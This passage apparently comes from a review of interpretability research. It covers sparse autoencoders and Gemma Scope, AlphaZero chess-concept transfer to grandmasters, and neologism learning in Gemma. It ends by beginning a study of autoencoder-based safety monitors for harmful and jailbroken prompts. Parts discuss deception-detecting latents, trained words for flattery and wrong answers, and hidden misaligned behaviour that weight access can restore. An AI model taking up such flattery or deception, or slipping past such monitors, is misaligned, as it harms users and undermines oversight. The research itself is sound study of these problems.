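The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

Take the two-number layer again, with the directions (1, 0) for "mentions a dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "is in French" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "is rude". Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these three directions and uses them in both halves, with every constant at zero. For a polite French sentence about the weather, the encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. The decoder then returns one French arrow, which is exactly the original activation. Here are the results for three sentences:

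| Sentence | Activation | Latents (dog, French, rude) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, French, about the weather | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
| Polite, French, about a dog | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.44) | 0.25 |
| Rude, French, about a dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second row the right latents are active, but interference between the arrows halves their values, so the reconstruction is too short. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for arrows that interfere much less. In the third row the loss is zero, the best possible score, even though the autoencoder has missed all three features. This shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove an autoencoder has found the features in the sentence.

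The sparsity penalty is needed because an activation can be a sum of these arrows in many ways. The three arrows cancel, so adding one of each changes nothing, and the latents (1, 2, 1) reconstruct the weather sentence just as well as (0, 1, 0). Someone reading the first list would think the sentence was rude and about a dog. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 for the first list and 0.2 for the second, so training favours the second. Researchers also have to fix the length of each decoder arrow at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the latents tiny and the arrows long.

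After training, nobody knows what any latent means, so researchers read the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. In a Google DeepMind example, one latent was active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so the team labelled it a feature for idioms.

### Shrinkage, gates and thresholds

The penalty also makes correct latents too weak, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the weather sentence, the French latent should have the value 1. If its value is f, the reconstruction error is (1 − f)² and the penalty is λf, so the total is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 1, the penalty reduces the latent to 0.5, half its correct value, without making the list any sparser.

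Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to the encoder's two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strong they are. Only the first job needs a penalty. Their Gated autoencoder therefore computes two scores for each latent, a gate score g and a magnitude score m:

f = step(g) × ReLU(m)

The step function is 1 when g is positive and 0 otherwise. If g is 0.3 and m is 1, the latent's value is 1, and a penalty on g no longer lowers that value. The two scores share a direction and differ only in scale and constant, so the design adds few parameters.

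A step function is hard to train because its slope is zero almost everywhere, which provides no information about which way to adjust the parameters. The team therefore penalised the positive part of g directly and added a second reconstruction task, in which the gate scores alone must rebuild the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This takes up to 50 per cent more computation, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders in their comparison 50 per cent more latents.

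The Gated version still performed better at every site the team tested in two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites it needed about half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. Shrinkage almost disappeared, but that explained only a small part of the gain. When the team took an ordinary autoencoder, froze its directions and corrected only the strengths, it still performed much worse than the Gated version. Training with the old penalty had apparently produced worse directions as well.

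To measure quality, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the real activation with the reconstruction and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared the increase in prediction loss with the increase when zeros replace the activation. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.1 with the reconstruction and to 12.0 with zeros, the autoencoder has recovered 99 per cent of the loss. The percentage makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeros raise the loss so much. The team's later papers used the increase from the reconstruction, here 0.1, as the main measure.

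They also asked people to rate latents without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from. On a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. That is too uncertain to establish an improvement, and the team said only that the two kinds were comparable.

Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, reached much the same result with a simpler design. A Gated encoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold, so they trained the threshold directly:

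JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the encoder's raw score for a latent, and θ is a positive threshold that training sets separately for each latent. The table gives some made-up raw scores for a French latent:

| Sentence | Raw score | ReLU | ReLU, constant lowered by 0.2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in French | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Half in French | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
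| English, mentions a croissant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| English | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With plain ReLU, the latent is slightly active on the croissant, which is a false alarm. Lowering the encoder's constant removes it but also weakens both correct readings. JumpReLU removes it without changing the correct readings.

The new design also replaced the penalty. The sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty) gave way to a simple count of how many are active, known as L0:

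L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

An active latent now adds λ to the loss whether its value is 0.6 or 6, so shrinking it doesn't lower the penalty unless it reaches zero. Suppose only one latent can account for some part of an activation, and its value there should be z. Switching it off removes λ from the loss but adds z² to the error, so it is worth keeping only if z² is greater than λ. If λ is 0.25, the ideal threshold is 0.5. Unlike the L1 penalty, which shrinks every active latent, the L0 penalty removes weak latents and leaves strong ones at full size.

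Researchers had avoided L0 because a count has no useful slope either. For any one activation, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing. But over thousands of activations, a few raw scores will lie just above the threshold, and raising it slightly would switch those latents off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the average loss has a slope, which they could estimate from activations whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if dropping these borderline cases adds less than λ of error on average, and lowers it if dropping them adds more.

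On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated ones with the same number of active latents. They matched or slightly beat TopK, a rival design that keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores, and took less compute to train than either. However, they had more latents than Gated autoencoders that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens. Such latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary. The team called the method a mild improvement, which seems right.

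The evidence that people could understand the latents was weaker. Five raters judged 405 of them and found the three designs about equally interpretable. In a larger automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from sample texts, then used it to predict the latent's activity on the same texts. Reusing the texts made the test easy. Even an autoencoder with random weights scored above zero, though well below the trained ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well either measure tracked usefulness for practical tasks.

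### Gemma Scope

The team then trained JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download. It announced the collection, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024 and described it that August in a technical report, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). In the 2B and 9B models, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters, the collection covers three sites in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

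| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Sites | Latents in each autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | all 26 | all three | about 16,000 and 66,000; also about 1 million at three layers' residual streams |
| 9B | all 42 | all three | about 16,000 and 131,000; also about 1 million at three layers' residual streams |
| 27B | 3 of 46 | residual stream | about 131,000 |
| 9B, tuned for chat | 3 of 42 | residual stream | about 16,000 and 131,000 |

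The two smaller models have 204 sites across their 68 layers, and two dictionary sizes at each site make 408 autoencoders. The main release has over 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million latents, though many of these latents probably overlap. The team published several versions of each autoencoder with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. The release also has extra dictionary sizes at one layer of each smaller model, so that researchers can study the effect of size.

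Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. In total, they used more than 20 per cent of the computing power needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. By Google DeepMind's comparison, that was about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, roughly the size of a million copies of English Wikipedia, because keeping them for weeks cost far less than generating them again.

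The main evaluation plotted the number of active latents against the increase in the model's prediction loss, using 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Errors in the residual stream increased the loss most, probably because every later layer depends on it. The autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the multilingual result was poor because the training text was mostly English. Autoencoders trained on the base 9B model worked nearly as well on the chat version as ones trained on that version, which matters because the public uses chat models.

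Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions, but some of the extra latents only split existing ones. A latent for dogs in a small dictionary might become separate latents for puppies, breeds and dog food in a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues did not know whether this made a dictionary more or less useful. This splitting gives some support to Hewitt and colleagues' point that every explanation has to settle on a level of abstraction, since researchers partly set that level when they choose the dictionary's size.

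The features a dictionary leaves out are a more serious problem for an audit. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that autoencoders completely miss some features that larger ones capture. So although a latent that tracks deception would give an auditor something to investigate, not finding one would be weak evidence that a model is honest. Capturing a feature that is rarely active in ordinary text would do little to reduce the training loss, so an autoencoder could easily miss it.

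None of these measurements could establish whether the latents match the model's own features because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. The team had earlier tried to avoid this kind of problem with Tracr, which turns a known program into a transformer so that researchers can test a method on a model they already understand. According to Shah and colleagues, few people used it because the resulting models are too unlike trained ones.

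### Why the team gave it away

A linear probe takes so little compute to train that an academic group can make its own, but few such groups could train hundreds of autoencoders. Earlier work on larger models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and much of it used models that outsiders could not examine. Lieberum and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to follow a computation from layer to layer, as in the Chinchilla study but with latents as the parts. They thought this would require autoencoders throughout the model.

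Shah and colleagues thought Gemma 2 was small enough for academics to work with fairly easily and large enough to do things worth explaining. The team released the autoencoders under a licence that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit. It also published a tutorial and Mishax, the software it had used to access the models' internals. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosted a demonstration that required no coding.

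Nanda also used the release to ask for help. In the technical report, he listed open problems that outsiders could study with the autoencoders. Some are about how models work, such as what happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Others are practical, such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and Nanda asked for comparisons with "fair baselines", simpler methods that might work as well. He also invited people to challenge the method itself, and asked whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model at all.

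When the team released the tools, it was open about the method being unproven. Shah and Farquhar report that the team later moved most of its own effort elsewhere after largely negative results on practical tasks. It kept supplying tools to outsiders, though, including Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models.

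## Can people learn concepts that only the model has?

To support her case for learning from machines, Kim needed an example of someone learning a concept that no one had before. Her group looked for one in chess because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries, programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and improvement is fairly easy to measure. AlphaZero also learned entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have copied its concepts from human games.

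### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, first checked which human concepts AlphaZero had (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to evaluate many continuations before the program picks a move. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

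"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" took some of its concepts, such as threats and king safety, from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers coded 116 more themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. Most probes did badly on versions of the network from about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. In later versions, accuracy rose quickly through the first half of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

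The team also fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from the pieces each side had left. During training, the piece values in this formula converged on the usual ones, with a queen worth far more than a pawn. King safety and mobility began to matter later in training. Kramnik had not yet seen the other results when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, and he described much the same order.

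So AlphaZero had learned much of what people know about chess without any human data. But McGrath and colleagues pointed out that probes show only correlation. For example, imbalance, a Stockfish measure, could be read from the early layers but had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimates.

The probes' failures are more relevant to Kim's claim. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to find as AlphaZero grew stronger, and when the team broke the later layers' activations into recurring patterns, it could not explain most of them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for human concepts were up to 85 per cent accurate in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations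 alien. Another possibility, which McGrath and colleagues mention for AlphaZero, is that the later layers are simply choosing a move.

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points. At one much-debated point in the Ruy Lopez opening, two of the trained networks assigned about 90 per cent probability to one reply, and two others assigned over 85 per cent to a different one. Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so a preference that looks like superhuman insight may be an accident of one training run.

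### Searching for a concept nobody has named

The 2022 paper ended with the question of whether people could learn something new from the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to answer it in a 2023 preprint, whose final version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

TCAV starts with examples of a concept that someone can already recognise. Schut and colleagues had no such examples, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. They took two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, and collected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. In these positions, the program had presumably learned something late in its training. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a weaker line that it rejected, and looked for a direction in activation space that separated the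 two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is a layer's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activation after t moves of the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most entries at zero. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

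Suppose the layer has two numbers. Its activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected line. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so suppose the chosen line must also score at least 1 higher at each move. The vector (0.5, 0) meets this requirement, since the chosen line scores 1.5 and then 2, while the rejected line scores 0.5 and then 1. The vector (0.5, −0.5) also meets it, but the computer picks (0.5, 0) because the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.5 rather than 1.

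Many vectors fit a single pair of lines. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues added more weak lines that branched off at later moves. They ignored pairs whose two lines AlphaZero rated about equal, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoided, such as losing a piece.

Schut and colleagues searched two late layers, which they chose by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. They treat these differences, of about 5 and 3 per cent, as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. The evidence is rather indirect because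 it concerns what happens in games, and a grandmaster may understand ideas that her opponents never give her a chance to use.

### Two filters

This search produced far more vectors than anyone could study, and many would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only concepts they could teach to another network. For each vector, they found other positions, which they called the concept's prototypes, where the vector also separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a weaker one.

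The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final version's first-choice move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

For the surviving concepts, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students taught with prototypes also did better than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain didn't come just from having a stronger teacher. But they also did better when tested on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good chess lessons in general rather than lessons in one concept.

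The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found one set of basic directions in the activations from human games and another in those from AlphaZero's games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set separately. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. In two dimensions, suppose the concept is (0, 1), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0.6, 0.8). The closest multiple of the human direction is a distance of 1 from the concept, and the closest multiple of the AlphaZero direction is 0.6 away, so the score is 0.4. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried.

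The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter seems the weaker of the two because the vectors came from AlphaZero's play, so AlphaZero's directions should fit them better even when the idea is old.

### Teaching four champions

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. Each received three or four of 13 concepts, with no overlap between players.

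In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player looked at roughly 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase.

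| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table has +6 for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16.) Altogether the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

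All four players improved, but four is a small sample. If they had learned nothing and each score had been as likely to rise as fall, all four would still have risen one time in 16. The first player also accounts for nearly half of the gain, and the other three went from 33 to 49 per cent.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error looks too small. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, which puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 calculated from the published figures. The gain may still be significant, but a few different answers could change that.

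The study also had no control group, a problem that more players would not fix. Some students in the network experiment trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test. Practice alone could have helped, because after a dozen puzzles in which the obvious attacking move was wrong, a strong player would start looking for a quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out the effect. They also mention that the puzzles differed in difficulty. Random assignment can't reliably even out those differences with only four puzzles per concept in each phase.

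Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so Schut and colleagues could have improved the design by also testing each player on another's concepts. If players had improved only on the concepts they had studied, practice would be a poor explanation. Someone else could still run this test, because all the puzzles are published. Outsiders can't repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, or check the players' individual answers, which are private.

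### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which justified a detour that looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn on h6.

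In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues say it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their description of the concept, which mentions exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, would fit many chess games. They also measured how it related to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they can't say exactly what the concept is. It could still be real, because much of chess skill is hard to put into words. Without a clearer description, though, it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned this concept or became a little better at guessing AlphaZero's moves.

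In their 2025 position paper with Nanda, Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a person looks at new positions and predicts whether the machine's concept is present. The grandmasters in the chess study never had to do this, so a player could have done well by calculating, without being able to recognize the concept.

People can learn from superhuman programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects stories of surprising AI behaviour, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after AlphaGo by abandoning some of their traditional strategies. But they did so without anyone extracting concept vectors for them. The case for Kim's method depends on whether people learn something from it that they would not learn from studying the machine's games, which her chess study did not test.

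Chess also makes learning easy to check, because researchers can compare a person's move with the one AlphaZero chose. They would have no check as convenient for someone learning how a language model represents honesty.

### A new word for a frozen model

The chess study avoided the problem of language by using examples. For language models, Kim's group proposed new words. In a February 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tested a word for variety in a small experiment. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model nearly always answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, the model varied its guesses much more and found the target far sooner.

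In October, Hewitt and colleagues followed up with a full study of neologism learning. A language model receives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and initially gave it the same embedding as an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single". They then trained only the new embedding and froze the rest of the model, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt doesn't include the new word.

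The training prompts were everyday questions followed by "Give me a ~concept answer", where ~concept stands for the new word. Each came with an answer that showed the concept and one that was typical of the unmodified model. The loss has two parts:

L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)) − (log p₀(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁻))]) − log σ(β[log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)])

Here y⁺ is the wanted answer and y⁻ the typical one. The model gives them probabilities p(y⁺) and p(y⁻), and p₀ is the probability before training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2. The first part rewards the new word for favouring the wanted answer over the typical one more than before. The second rewards it for making the wanted answer more likely in its own right. Some made-up numbers show why both are there:

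| | log p(y⁺) | log p(y⁻) | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −40 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Wanted answer becomes likelier | −40 | −45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Both answers become less likely | −60 | −80 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

In the last row, the wanted answer is much more likely than the typical one, but only because the typical one has become so unlikely. Judged by the first part alone, this would be a success, even though the model might now produce nonsense instead of either answer.

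Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven concepts, using 700 questions with three sets of answers each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers each word closed. For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

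| Concept | Normal answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

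The method closed 92 per cent of the gap on average, a strong result given how little it changes. When the researchers instead put ten examples in Gemma's prompt, they closed only 46 per cent of the gap on the five concepts tested. The training was less necessary for larger models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96 per cent with the same kind of prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried five randomly chosen concepts from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues for comparing ways of steering language models. The concepts included references to islands and forms of the word "write". A judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and following the original instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, which penalises a model that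 mentions islands constantly but doesn't follow the instruction.

Answers prompted with the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 overall, compared with at most 0.4 for ordinary answers. Answers prompted with a plain English description of the concept scored between 1.72 and 1.92. The word did about as well as the description on four concepts and worse on the fifth, which was about payments. This makes sense because Gemma wrote the training answers when prompted with that description.

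Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, made the same comparison on another model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and an English instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction scored 86 per cent and the word 69 per cent. When they used both words in one prompt, the score for the second word fell to 23 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues combined words more successfully, especially after training each word in a range of sentences.

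All of this control goes in one direction, from people to the model. The researchers already knew what flattery was, and they had produced the training answers by telling another model to flatter the user as much as possible.

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma about the new words, and they call its replies self-verbalisations. Gemma had learned the words only from example answers, without definitions, yet it described the word for wrong answers as calling for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

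A model can also make up such descriptions, so the researchers devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonym" for a word that has the same effect on the model as a new word but seems unrelated to a human reader. The idea came from an early experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its output included "lack" and a claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team first took this for a failure. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model,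 the same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. A recipe for tiramisu shrank to little more than a list of ingredients.

"Lack" closes about 65 per cent of the gap, but some other words also work well. In a later run, "statement" brought the average down to 7 sentences and "text" to 17.7, while "record" had no effect. The effect therefore depends on which word is used, but "lack" is less exceptional than it first appears. It is still the best candidate in these experiments for something a person learned about a machine's vocabulary, because it would have been hard to guess and a prediction based on it proved correct for a second model.

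The other synonyms worked less well. On average, the best one for each concept closed 39 per cent of the gap. Many synonyms also seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers copied at the start. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact" and "precise" as synonyms. In such cases the model may be describing the original word rather than what training added to the embedding.

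Longer descriptions did much better. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. However, Gemma often wrote its replies in the style of the concept. A reply full of "like" reveals the concept whatever it says about the word, and the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on this. The same could have happened with flattery or very short answers. If so, the instructions came as much from Gemini's reading of the examples as from Gemma's description of itself.

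A more basic problem with plug-in evaluation is that a misleading description can pass, because the method tests whether a description produces a similar score. The clearest example is the concept of wrong answers. The training answers were factually wrong, but the instruction from the questionnaire was to be confused or unhelpful, use random words, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the new word did, because a judge marks gibberish as wrong too. Someone who read the instruction would get a poor idea of what the word had come to mean. Hewitt also writes that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe concepts in this way.

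### Words for the machine's own concepts

Two experiments came closer to capturing a concept specific to the model. In the February paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the best and worst of them. The word was meant to represent the qualities Gemma scores highly. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, and those requested as "extremely not" good averaged 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly every answer a 4. The researchers did learn a little about what Gemma scores highly, noticing that the good answers were effusive and that the opposite request led to a refusal.

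In October they trained a word for a property that has no everyday name: being an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent with a prompt containing five examples. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When asked for all three properties at once, the model scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, where 1 is perfect.

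This is the strongest evidence that a word can carry a concept people find hard to describe. A user could ask for a "likely" answer and often get one without knowing what makes an answer likely for Gemini. The October study measured its results with word counts, simple programs and judge models. It did not teach anyone a concept and then test them on new cases, which the chess study at least tried to do.

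### What others have done with the method

Later researchers have mostly used new words to control models. *Concept Tokens* (2026) also passes knowledge from people to the model, by training a new word on text about a concept instead of sample answers. One experiment replaces every mention of the Eiffel Tower in its Wikipedia article with a new token, and another does the same for an invented tower in Montevideo, to test whether an embedding can store facts the model never knew.

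In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Africa and Holmes use a new word to stop users from triggering bad behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly in general. An existing remedy puts an instruction asking for reckless advice before those examples, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves better without it. But any user can type the instruction, so Africa and Holmes replace it with a new word and delete the word's embedding before release.

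When someone typed the English instruction, one of their models gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time with the older method and 0.1 per cent of the time with the new word. The new method also worked for training data that rewarded cheating on tasks, but failed for flattery of users' mistakes and for harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour rather than removing it. An attacker with access to the weights could bring much of the behaviour back in two of the three models they tested.

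Africa and Holmes also went further than Hewitt and colleagues in teaching the model what a word means. Their training includes questions about which of two answers shows more of the trait, and which change would remove it. These questions would also be a good test for people, but Africa and Holmes put them only to the model. Their method works best if no user can type the word.

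## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts a safety monitor needs?

Nanda asked outsiders to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods when his team released Gemma Scope. The team then published its own comparison in March 2025. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that mattered to people outside the field and could be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help detect a model's hidden aims, they should already be useful for some task, and perform about as well on it as simpler methods.

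The researchers chose to detect harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts. This is a realistic task for a safety monitor, and it's too hard to do with a list of forbidden words.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

The test used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

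Smith and colleagues then made the prompts harder to classify. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, most of which ask the model to play a role. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless prompts that still look harmful, by keeping the text but changing the task, for example to counting the words in the text.

The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewrites that had not appeared in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

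They scored each detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

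The team expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can put weight on every number in the activation, so it can learn any pattern that separates the two classes in training. If the harmful training prompts happened to be longer, the probe might partly learn length. It would still do well on the validation prompts, where the harmful ones are also longer, but fail on prompts from elsewhere.

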